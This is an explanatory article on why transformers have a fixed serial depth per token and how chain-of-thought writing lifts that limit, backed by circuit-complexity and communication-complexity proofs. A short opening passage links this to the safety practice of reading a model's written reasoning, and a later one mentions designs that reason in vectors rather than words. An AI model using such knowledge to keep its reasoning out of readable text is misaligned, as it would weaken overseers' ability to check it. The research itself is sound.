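# Fixed computation per token and the limits of serial reasoning in transformers

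## How a transformer spends computation on each token

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, picks one and adds it to the text. Nearly all such models are transformers, a neural-network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer puts every token through the same fixed number of layers, whether the next word is obvious or the answer to a difficult sum. This limits how many calculations it can do in succession, each using the result of the last, before it picks a token.

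Models can get around the limit on serial computation per token by writing out intermediate results, which become input for later tokens. This written reasoning is called chain of thought (CoT). How much a model needs CoT matters for understanding what transformers can compute, and also for safety, because developers read it to check a model's reasoning. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) base the case for these checks partly on the limit, because a long enough piece of serial reasoning has to pass through the text.

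### From prompt to next token

A neural network is a very long list of multiplications and additions. Training sets the multipliers, which are called the model's parameters, or weights. The worked example below has 70 billion parameters in 80 layers, the same as Meta's Llama 3 70B, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes.

The model first looks up each token of the prompt in a table, the embedding, which turns it into a vector. Here the vector is a list of 8,192 numbers, and its length is called the model's width. The model also has to register the token's position in the text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out the textbook version, which does this by adding a second vector at this point. From then on, every position has its own running vector, which the layers add to rather than replace.

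Each layer adds to the running vector twice. The attention block comes first, and it is the only place where information moves between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. A mask hides later positions, so the block compares each query only with the keys at its own position and earlier ones, multiplying the two vectors number by number and summing the products to get a score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the block adds the weighted average of the values to the running vector. Llama 3 70B does this 64 times in parallel in every layer, with different weights each time.

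The feed-forward block then processes each position separately. In the example, it expands the vector from 8,192 numbers to 28,672, applies a simple non-linear function (the textbook one sets negative numbers to zero), and reduces the result back to 8,192 numbers.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities. It then either picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from embedding to next token.

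The model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel in one pass, because they are all available at the start. It has to generate new tokens one per pass because, as *Block Transformer* (2024) explains, each needs the previous output as its input. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens at each layer in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey, puts the cache's size at roughly 320 KiB per token for a 70-billion-parameter model that shares keys and values between attention heads, or 40 GiB for a prompt of 128K tokens.

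### Where a result can travel

Suppose an 80-layer model computes a useful result at layer 60 while processing one token. Layer 61 can use that result at the same position and, through the cache, at every later position, but layer 20 cannot use it at any position. Any computation that builds on the result therefore has only the 20 layers above it, no matter how many tokens follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues picture the layers stacked vertically and the text running from left to right, so hidden results move only up or to the right.

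In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) explained how this limits a transformer's ability to track something that keeps changing. Suppose a short program repeatedly changes a variable, and some of the changes depend on its current value. Each time the model updates the variable, the new value sits at least one layer higher than the old one, so after enough updates the model runs out of layers. They built an alternative in which the bottom layer can read what the top layers computed for earlier tokens. Given 100 random moves on a small grid, it found the final position every time, while an ordinary transformer did so 68% of the time. The models were small, and poor training could account for part of the gap, so the experiment illustrates the limit but doesn't prove it. The proofs come from circuit complexity.

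Designers accept the restriction because it makes training fast. During training the whole text is already available, so a layer can process all its positions at once, provided that none of them needs a higher layer's result from the previous token. ACM Queue credits much of the transformer's success to this efficient use of parallel hardware. Fan and colleagues built an alternative that must process the text token by token.

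In standard generation, information from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only through the sampled token. The model looks the new token up in the embedding table, and it enters at layer 1 with all 80 layers ahead of it. A reasoning state therefore has to become a vocabulary item before the lower layers can use it. *Tyler* (2026) says this must happen before the state can influence what comes next at all, which is slightly too strong because the cache also carries intermediate results forward. Some newer designs add another route by running layers more than once or by feeding vectors back in place of words. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra runs layers more than once.

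### Arithmetic, width and depth

The computation a model does per token can be described by three different quantities. Total arithmetic is the number of operations. Parallel width is the number of operations that can happen at the same time. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before.

Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions in total, but with enough helpers it takes only ten rounds (the depth), with 512 additions in the first round (the greatest width), 256 in the second, and so on. If a list has another name beside each name, following it from name to name ten times takes only ten lookups, but helpers can't speed this up because each lookup starts from the name found in the previous one. A transformer is extremely good at the first kind of job but has difficulty with the second.

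Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, as *CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on a code-writing model, explains, so the weights in the example require about 2 × 70 billion = 140 billion operations. The chapter *Serving LLaMA 3-70B on TPUs* in Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (2025) uses the same figure. Attention adds operations that depend on the length of the text. For every earlier token, in every layer, the model compares a query with a key and adds in a value, and each of these steps takes two operations per unit of width. That makes 4 × layers × context length × width operations, or about 2.6 million for each token already in the context.

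| Tokens in context | Operations for the weights | Operations for attention | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 140 billion | 2.6 billion | 80 |
| 10,000 | 140 billion | 26 billion | 80 |
| 100,000 | 140 billion | 262 billion | 80 |

The two amounts of computation are equal at about 53,000 tokens. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, another chapter of the DeepMind textbook, puts the crossover at eight times the width, or about 64,000 tokens, for a generic model whose layers hold somewhat more weights. Some published formulas, including the one in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), have a 2 where the one above has a 4. The smaller constant fits the average over a whole text, because tokens attend on average to only half of it, while the newest token attends to all of it.

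At 100,000 tokens the model does almost three times as much arithmetic per token as at 1,000, but it still has 80 layers, so the extra work is done in parallel within the layers. Each layer involves many steps, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues count as operations with at most two inputs. For Google's Gemma 3 27B they find a depth of at most 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. The logarithm comes from summing over the context in pairs, as with the 1,024 numbers. Doubling the context doubles the arithmetic of full attention but adds only 20 steps to a bound of more than 11,000. The figure is an upper bound because the same computation might be arranged in fewer steps.

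Two common techniques reduce the computation per token but leave this ceiling unchanged or lower it. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a model with 116.8 billion parameters in 36 layers. Each layer has 128 experts and uses four per token, so only 5.1 billion parameters are active and the weights require about 10 billion operations. That is a fourteenth of the number in the example above, although this model has more parameters in total. The experts in a layer run in parallel, so adding more of them adds no depth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that such models are probably shallower than dense ones, which use all their weights on every token. The second technique, early exit, takes the answer from an intermediate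 layer when confidence in it already seems high. This saves work on easy tokens, but hard tokens still go through every layer and get no extra ones.

Developers also reduce the computation and memory that attention needs. In every second layer of gpt-oss, attention is limited to the most recent 128 tokens. In *Self-Pruned Key-Value Attention*, Szilvasy, Faysse and colleagues (2026) trained models to select which keys and values to keep for the long term, which shrank the cache by a factor of three to ten with little loss of quality. These methods help with long texts, but they do not give the model more consecutive steps per token.

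### What a token can carry

The chosen token carries little information back to the bottom layer. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, so identifying one takes log₂ 201,088, or 17.6 bits. A vector of 8,192 numbers, each 16 bits, can hold 131,072 bits, roughly 7,400 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison for a vector of 2,560 numbers and gets a factor of about 2,700. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out that choosing one token discards any other plausible next steps, or uncertainty between them, that the final vector represented.

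These ratios compare upper limits, not how much information models actually transmit. A vector's usable capacity depends on how many of its coordinates vary independently and how many values later layers can tell apart, a condition that *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) builds into its formula. Some evidence suggests that the usable part is still large. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) recovered up to 1,568 tokens of text from one input vector, but it optimised each vector for its particular text, which is much more than a model does in normal use.

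Tokens also carry less information than they could. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of Qwen3-8B's choice at more than a million tokens of reasoning that the model wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. The model was nearly certain of just over half of the tokens, with entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672 (about one bit, if the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual).

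Entropy measures how unpredictable a token is, and even a wholly predictable token can save the model work. If a model has just computed that 17 × 23 is 391, it will write "391" with near certainty. Once written, the number is available at layer 1, whereas before it existed only near the top of the stack. A token carries only a few bits, but those are enough if they encode the result that later steps need. This limit matters more when the intermediate state is large or vague, because the model then has to spell it out over many tokens or leave part of it out.

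### How models came to write their working

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) asked why models that could write programs were so bad at predicting the programs' output. Part of their explanation was that a model has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot adjust the amount of computation in a single pass to the difficulty of the problem. Earlier researchers had proposed new architectures that adjust their own computing time. Nye and colleagues kept the transformer and instead trained models to write intermediate steps into a "scratchpad" before the answer. To add 29 and 57, a model would write that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carry 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the total. They also saw a benefit in the limited information a token can carry, because rounding each step to definite symbols should stop small errors from building up.

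After training on numbers of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely on nine and ten digits, at every size up to a billion parameters. Models with a scratchpad improved as they got larger. On simple artificial Python programs, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 20% to 41.5%. With only a few hundred human-written programs to learn from, however, the scratchpad model got 5% right and the model that answered directly got 10%, so extra steps help little when a model has not learned what to write in them.

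Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that very large models needed no special training to reason step by step, only eight worked examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models, while models well below 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and gained nothing. In two control tests, the model either wrote a row of dots before answering or wrote its reasoning after the answer, and in both it did about as well as with no working at all. Dots add passes, and so more arithmetic, but they carry no result down to the lower layers. Reasoning written after the answer does carry results, but too late to affect the answer. Both findings are consistent with the written content mattering, though the models had never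 practised with dots, and training might have made a difference.

Since 2024 developers have trained models to produce long chains of thought, mostly by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Wang and colleagues list OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 among these reasoning models. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers, writes over 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on average on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. If each token depended on the one before it, the computation would run through about 480,000 layers in sequence, compared with 24 for an answer given at once. In practice the dependence is surely looser, and much of the text is phrasing, so the useful chain must be shorter.

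## Circuit-complexity proofs about a single forward pass

Researchers compare transformers with Boolean circuits to prove limits that hold whatever a transformer's weights are. Boolean circuits are an older mathematical model of computation in which serial depth is one of the main quantities.

### Circuits and their classes

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates with no loops. Its inputs are bits, and each gate computes a simple function of its input bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate swaps 0 and 1. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth corresponds to running time on hardware with unlimited parallelism.

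Each circuit takes a fixed number of bits, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. If designers could choose each circuit freely, a family could "solve" problems that no program can solve, such as whether the nth program on some list ever halts, by having the right answer for each n built in. Complexity theorists therefore usually require uniformity, meaning that one program with very little memory can print the circuit for any n. The requirement suits transformers, which use the same weights for texts of every length.

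Theorists sort problems into classes by how the resources needed to solve them grow with n. The circuits in the table all have polynomial size, meaning the number of gates is at most some fixed power of n.

| Class | What it allows | Example of a problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth, with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two long binary numbers |
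| TC0 | The same, plus gates that take a majority vote | Adding up n numbers |
| NC1 | Circuits of two-input gates, with depth proportional to log n | Evaluating a logical formula |
| L (logarithmic space) | Programs with working memory proportional to log n, enough for a few pointers into the input | Finding whether two points in a network are connected |
| P (polynomial time) | Programs whose running time is at most a fixed power of n | Evaluating any given circuit |

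Each class contains the ones above it. For example, TC0 lies inside NC1 because a tree of two-input gates with depth proportional to log n can replace a majority gate. Only the step from AC0 to TC0 has been proven strict. Furst, Saxe and Sipser showed in 1984 that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need more than polynomial size to compute majority. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed even whether TC0 equals P as an open question. Most theorists expect all these classes to differ.

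TC0 circuits have constant depth, but they can sort lists and multiply and divide long numbers. Placing a model in TC0 therefore does not restrict it to trivial tasks.

### From layers to gates

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that uniform TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision. Log precision means that each value inside the model has at most c × log₂ n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant.

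The proof replaces the transformer with gates one piece at a time, mainly by using lookup tables. A function of c × log₂ n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a polynomial-size circuit can use one AND gate to recognise each input and one OR gate to compute each output bit. This circuit has depth three, counting the NOT gates on the inputs, no matter how complicated the function is. For n = 1,024 tokens and c = 2, the input has 20 bits and the table has about a million rows.

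A table for the averaging step in attention would be too large, because the step's inputs are the values at all n positions and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with n. The circuit therefore needs majority gates for this step. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate becomes a threshold gate, which outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. A row of threshold gates, one for each k, counts the ones among n bits in a single step. Adding n multi-digit numbers takes more steps, but how many does not depend on n. Because computers round such sums, Merrill and Sabharwal convert the numbers to long integers, add them exactly and round the total.

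The depth of the simulation then adds up as follows:

- Looking up the embeddings takes depth 3.
- Comparing every query with every key takes depth 3, for all pairs at once.
- Adding up the scores, which gives the total that the weights are divided by, takes depth s.
- Multiplying each value by its weight takes depth 3.
- Adding up the weighted values takes depth s.
- The rest of the layer, including the feed-forward block, takes depth 3.

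Each layer adds 9 + 2s to the circuit's depth, so a transformer with d layers needs a circuit of depth 3 + d(9 + 2s). For 80 layers, this is 723 + 160s. A longer text makes the circuit wider but does not change its depth.

To make the result uniform, Merrill and Sabharwal pad all copies of each part of the circuit to the same size. A program can then use a few counters to calculate where any gate belongs, so it can print the circuit without storing it.

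For a real model, the circuit would be too large to build. The proof counts a position's whole vector as one value, which has 131,072 bits in the earlier example. For a text of 128K tokens, log₂ n is 17, so c would have to be about 7,700 and the table would have n^7,700 rows. That is still a polynomial, which is all the theorem needs, since it describes how the required depth grows and does not give an efficient way to run a model.

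In the opposite direction, Merrill and Sabharwal also constructed a transformer with 2d layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d if the prompt contains a description of the circuit. Kolaitis and Sengupta add that transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if their width may grow polynomially with the input length, a result they credit to Li and colleagues. Under these assumptions, TC0 is therefore close to an exact description of what one forward pass can do.

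The theorem covers only one forward pass. It doesn't apply to a model that reads back its own output, which is why writing out steps can lift the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have a similar limit, because TC0 contains the problems that enough processors can solve in constant time.

### What the assumptions mean for a real model

The circuit-complexity class of a single forward pass depends on the model's type of attention and numerical precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results, all for transformers with a fixed number of layers and no written intermediate steps.

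| Attention | Bits per number | All solvable problems lie in |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: each head reads only the position with the highest score | Unlimited, for rational numbers | AC0 |
| Softmax | Constant | AC0 |
| Softmax | Proportional to log n | TC0 |

Real models use softmax attention. Hard attention is a simplification that makes proofs easier, because a head that reads only one position can't average, so a circuit can simulate it without majority gates.

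Real models have constant precision, since they store numbers in 16 or 32 bits however long the text is. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved the AC0 result for this case, assuming that the model rounds after every addition. Because of this rounding, the model can't count past a fixed limit. The 16-bit format bfloat16, for instance, keeps eight significant binary digits, so counting up by ones stops at 256 because 257 rounds back down to 256. AI chips commonly keep running totals in 32 bits, where counting stops at about 16.8 million. That limit is far beyond the length of most texts in use, so AC0 makes real models look weaker than they are in practice.

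Log precision avoids this by giving each number a constant number of extra bits whenever the text doubles in length. This is enough for each position to point to a few other positions, but not enough to pack the whole text into one vector. The theoretical model has slightly more precision than real hardware, so a real transformer can't compute anything that a log-precision transformer can't. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Chiang, in *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2025), proved that the TC0 result holds for softmax attention with log precision under another formal treatment. Earlier proofs that transformers can perform any computation assumed infinitely precise numbers, which Merrill and Sabharwal consider less realistic.

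### Why theorists shuffle cups

To show a limit on transformers, researchers need a simple problem that probably lies outside TC0, and they usually choose state tracking. In one example, a ball is under one of five cups in a row. Each input token describes a move, such as "swap the cups in positions 1 and 3", and the task is to determine where the ball ends up.

Suppose the ball starts at position 1 and the moves swap positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 4. The ball goes to 3, then to 4, stays there during the third move, and returns to 1. A person watching has to update the ball's position after every move, and the effect of each move depends on where the ball was just before it.

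David Barrington proved in 1989 that composing permutations (rearrangements) of five objects is complete for NC1, which means that constant-depth circuits can translate any problem in NC1 into a list of such permutations to compose. If constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates (the class TC0) could compose every such list, they could solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1.

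The translation turns logic gates into shuffles. Each AND gate uses two permutations, A and B, in four moves: do A, do B, undo A, undo B. If either permutation does nothing, the other is cancelled by its reversal and the cups keep their order. If both move the cups, A and B can be chosen so that the cups end up in a new order. The four moves therefore act as an AND gate, since they change the order only if A and B are both "on". With five cups, A and B can be chosen so that the result is again a cycle through all five, which can serve as A or B in a larger gate. A circuit of depth k × log₂ n becomes a list of at most n^(2k) moves, which is still polynomial.

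This trick fails with four or fewer objects, because by the third level of nesting the moves always cancel and every object returns to its place. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can compose permutations of up to four objects.

Following only one ball is no easier than following all five cups, because five copies of the circuit, each with a different starting position, would give the whole arrangement. Allowing only swaps doesn't make the problem much easier, since any rearrangement of five cups takes at most four swaps. So a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't follow the ball through lists of every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

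For constant precision, the result doesn't depend on a conjecture because, as Li and colleagues note, composing permutations of five objects lies outside AC0. Tracking the ball is outside AC0 even with two cups. If every move either swaps the cups or leaves them alone, the ball's position depends on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and AC0 circuits can't determine that for long lists of moves.

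### Paths through a network

Graph connectivity is another standard test. The input describes the points of a network, called vertices, and the connections between them. The task is to determine whether a path leads from one given vertex to another. Chaining simple inferences is a problem of this kind. Each rule of the form "if A, then B" is a one-way connection from A to B, and a conclusion follows from a fact if a path leads from the fact to the conclusion.

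Connectivity in networks with two-way connections is complete for logarithmic space, and the problem is at least as hard with one-way connections. A fixed-depth transformer can therefore solve either version for networks of every size only if TC0 equals L. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal also conclude that what a model computes in one pass is no harder than checking connectivity in a two-way network, even if the model has billions of parameters.

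If a rule can have several premises, as in "if A and B, then C", the problem becomes complete for P. Deciding whether a grammar given in the prompt can generate a sentence is also complete for P, at least if the grammar may contain rules that produce nothing. A fixed-depth transformer cannot solve either problem unless TC0 equals P, which would make all the classes between them equal too.

### Combining moves in pairs

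Another way to find the ball is to combine moves instead of following it through each one. Someone else could work out the combined effect of the third and fourth moves without knowing where the ball is after the second. The table shows where each pair of moves in the example above sends a cup from every position.

| Position before | After moves 1 and 2 together | After moves 3 and 4 together | After all four moves |
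|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Each entry in the last column comes from looking up the first pair's result in the table for the second pair. For example, the first pair moves a cup from 1 to 4, and the second pair moves it from 4 back to 1. As with the 1,024 numbers in the earlier example, combining 1,024 moves in pairs takes ten rounds instead of 1,023 successive steps.

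The same pairing method works for every regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading each string once from left to right. A machine that tracks five cups needs 120 states, one for each arrangement. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu and colleagues used this method to build transformers whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates. They also found constant-depth shortcuts for some machines, including those that only count in a cycle. Barrington's theorem implies that no constant-depth shortcut exists for five cups unless TC0 equals NC1.

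Liu and colleagues' logarithmic construction needs different weights for each input length, and it leaves out the residual connections, through which each layer adds to the running vector. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed both limitations. Their transformer repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times (the brackets mean rounding up), then applies nine final layers, and the same weights work for inputs of every length. Much of the block works out which positions should combine their results in a given round, which requires dividing position numbers and finding remainders. If every layer may have its own weights, this part becomes much simpler, and 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, or 45 layers for 1,024 updates.

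A transformer can solve graph connectivity by repeated doubling. It first records which pairs of vertices are directly connected, then in each round combines pairs of known paths that meet at a midpoint. For example, there is a path of up to eight steps from i to j if some vertex k is within four steps of i and j is within four steps of k. Each round doubles the length of the paths it can find, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 vertices. The construction takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n vertices.

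Doubling can also speed up the name lookups in the earlier example, if every name has its own helper. Each helper finds the name two steps ahead in the first round, four steps ahead in the second, and so on. Ten lookups then take four rounds, instead of the ten that seem necessary when all the work starts from the first name.

The formulas show how much a given number of layers guarantees:

| Layers | Updates to a small state | Vertices in a network |
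|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16 | 8 |
| 36 | 128 | 512 |
| 80 | 262,144 | 2.1 billion |

The introduction to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* gives 440,000 updates for 80 layers, but that figure omits the rounding up. All of these are lengths that one construction can handle, and a better one might handle longer lengths with the same number of layers.

The figures for networks also leave out the large number of tokens the model needs. For n vertices, it needs n² tokens to describe the connections and n³ filler tokens, one for each combination of a start, a midpoint and an end. A network of 128 vertices requires about 2.1 million filler tokens. A context of 128K tokens has room for only 50 vertices, for which 30 layers are enough, so context length would limit an 80-layer model long before depth did. The construction also needs some attention heads that can attend to later positions, which ordinary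 text generators don't have.

Extra width can replace some depth, but the width needed grows quickly as depth falls. A model that combined four moves at a time could process 1,024 moves in five rounds, but a table covering every combination of four arrangements would have 120⁴, or about 207 million, rows. To finish in two rounds, the model would have to combine 32 moves at a time, using a table with about 10⁶⁶ rows. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially. In their experiments on small trained models, adding about five layers doubled the number of permutations the models could track.

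### How far the limits reach

Most of the impossibility results depend on TC0 being smaller than NC1, L or P, which nobody knew how to prove when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote their survey. *Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations* (2024) explains part of the difficulty. Techniques from the 1980s work against AC0 and some slightly larger classes, but Razborov and Rudich's "natural proofs" barrier keeps them from establishing the required bounds for TC0. Proving limits on transformers directly doesn't avoid the problem. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that for transformers without a mask, such a proof would itself imply new lower bounds on constant-depth circuits.

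AI systems have recently settled some related questions, not always as theorists expected. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive many other hardness results, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) explain in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. A month later, Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. According to *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), the proof shows that circuits that only add and multiply need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a sum of products taken from a table of numbers.

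Neither proof decides whether TC0 equals NC1. The refutation does show that a widely accepted hardness assumption can be false. On the other hand, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects even a proof of P ≠ NP before long, so the conjectures about TC0 may be settled too. If TC0 equals NC1, polynomial-size circuits of some constant depth could track the cups, though that depth might be far greater than a practical model's.

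A few limits, including the AC0 results for constant precision, hold without any conjecture. For log precision, the upper bound is uniform TC0, which lies inside L, and L is provably smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial memory. General planning, which means deciding whether some sequence of actions leads to a goal, is among the hardest problems in that larger class. Merrill and Sabharwal can therefore list planning as impossible for a fixed-depth transformer without relying on an unproved assumption.

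The theorems are also about perfect performance, so a transformer that fails on one rare input of each length doesn't contradict them. But composing arbitrary permutations of five objects can't be hard only on rare inputs. Any list of permutations can be randomized by inserting a random permutation after each entry and its inverse just before the next. Merging each original entry with its neighbours then gives a list that looks completely random but has the same overall effect, apart from the last random permutation, which is easy to undo. A circuit that got 60% of random lists right could therefore solve any list by processing many randomized versions of it and taking the most common answer. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, fixed-depth transformers must fail on a substantial share of long random lists.

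The bounds are asymptotic, so they show that a model of fixed depth eventually fails as the list of moves grows, but not at what length. With five cups, the pairing construction shows that an 80-layer model could track the ball through at least 262,144 moves, a list longer than most prompts. The theory therefore doesn't explain why a model of that depth would lose the ball after 50 moves. Training might not find the right weights, or the model might need many of its layers for other work, such as understanding the wording of the moves. For a 24-layer model, the construction guarantees only 16 moves, so a shortage of depth is a more plausible explanation.

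Pairing works for the cups because the combined effect of any number of moves fits in a table with five entries. A program with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, so a full table for the combined effect of two instructions would have over a million entries for 20 bits and more than 10³⁰ for 100 bits. Some programs have structure that allows a shorter description, but no general method is known. Merrill and Sabharwal say it is unclear whether their approach works even for multiplying a long list of matrices whose entries are arbitrary whole numbers.

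Theorists expect no such shortcut for P-complete problems. Unless every problem in P is highly parallelisable, a transformer whose depth grows as any fixed power of log n can't evaluate arbitrary circuits or follow arbitrary rules with several premises. Tracking cups is the cleaner case for separating TC0 from NC1, but P-complete problems are better candidates for reasoning that a model can't do in one forward pass even with moderately more layers.

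## Communication proofs about chains of lookups

Suppose a prompt lists the father of everyone in a village, then the mother of everyone, and then asks who the mother of Ivan's father is. To answer, a model has to look up Ivan in the first list and then his father in the second. This is called function composition. If g gives each person's father and f gives each person's mother, the answer is f(g(Ivan)). The two facts are in different places in the prompt, and the model can combine them only through attention.

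A second family of proofs counts the bits that attention can move between parts of a prompt. The method comes from communication complexity, which studies how much people must tell each other to solve a problem when each holds only part of it. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) describes a classic problem from 1982 called pointer chasing. Alice and Bob each have a table, and they must look up a name in one table, the result in the other, and so on in turn. They can do this by sending each other one name at a time, but with one round fewer they need exponentially more bits. In the proofs about transformers, each layer corresponds to a round. The main results need no unproved conjecture, unlike those that place a task outside TC0.

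### What one layer can learn

Peng and colleagues replace the parts of the prompt with three people. Faye has the list of mothers, Grace has the list of fathers, and Xavier has to answer. All three know that the question is about Ivan. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other.

Grace's message can be as long as she likes, so Xavier can learn from it who Ivan's father is. Faye doesn't know who the father is, so she can't send only the entry Xavier needs, and her message has to cover her whole list. If the list has n people and each could have any of n mothers, there are n^n possible lists, and it takes n × log₂ n bits to tell them all apart. If Faye sends fewer bits, she must send the same message for at least two different lists. These lists differ in at least one entry, and if that is the entry for Ivan's father, Xavier can't know which answer is right.

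In an attention layer, Faye's message is short. At the answering position, each head adds up the weighted values from all positions and divides the total by the sum of the weights. Both sums split into a part from the mothers, a part from the fathers and a part from the question. If each value has d numbers, the part from the mothers consists of d + 1 numbers per head, however long the list is. With H heads and p bits per number, the answering position receives at most H × (d + 1) × p bits from the list. A single layer therefore can't answer every such question if n × log₂ n exceeds this limit.

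Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, gives the dimensions of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. It has 28 heads per layer, with 128 numbers per head at 16 bits each. That makes 28 × 129 × 16 = 57,792 bits, so a layer this size must fail on some lists of about 4,700 people or more. For 10,000 people, a random list holds about 133,000 bits, and by the theorem the layer must answer at least 18% of random questions wrong. A real layer would probably do much worse. If Faye used her bits to send complete entries, she could cover only 4,349 people, and Xavier would have to guess 57% of the time. Peng and colleagues add that a weighted average is a very poor way to encode a list.

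The obstacle arises even in a single lookup. Peng and colleagues point out that their proof also covers a prompt that lists birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", if the answer must appear at the last token. The last position doesn't yet hold Einstein's name when the layer begins, so it can't search the list for that name.

The argument fails if numbers have unlimited precision, because a single number could then encode the whole prompt. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, handled this case by limiting the network that processes the average. Even with infinite precision, a one-layer model can compose functions only if its vectors or its output network grow as a power of n. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) removes this limit by changing the attention rule to score tokens three at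 a time instead of in pairs. The sums no longer split into separate parts for Faye and Grace, and one layer of constant size can compose two functions.

### Sixteen hops in six layers

A second layer of ordinary attention also solves the problem. The first layer brings the name of Ivan's father to the answering position, and the second uses it to search the list of mothers. Following a chain this way takes about one layer per lookup, but transformers can often do it with far fewer layers.

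Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, studied k-hop lookup in strings of letters. One hop goes from a letter to its most recent earlier occurrence, then one place to the right. In the string "baebcabebdea", one hop from the final "a" leads to the "b" after the previous "a". A second hop leads from that "b" to the "c" after the previous "b".

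They proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops (the brackets mean rounding down). The method is the same doubling as in the earlier name-lookup example. For 16 hops, the model needs six layers:

| Layer | What each position has stored afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | The letter just before it |
| 2 | Where one hop leads |
| 3 | Where 2 hops lead |
| 4 | Where 4 hops lead |
| 5 | Where 8 hops lead |
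| 6 | Where 16 hops lead |

From the third layer on, each position looks up the location it has stored and copies the location stored there. For example, a position that stores where 4 hops lead copies the 4-hop result from that location, so it now stores where 8 hops lead. Taking one hop per layer would require 17 layers. If k is not a power of two, each position also stores a second result that combines the distances it needs. For example, 13 hops are 8 + 4 + 1 and take five layers.

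The construction needs only one head per layer, vectors of constant length, and log precision. By this formula, 28 layers are enough for 134 million hops, far more than an ordinary prompt could contain. Training can find such solutions, at least in small models. Sanford and colleagues trained models with four, five and six layers, which handled up to 4, 8 and 16 hops respectively.

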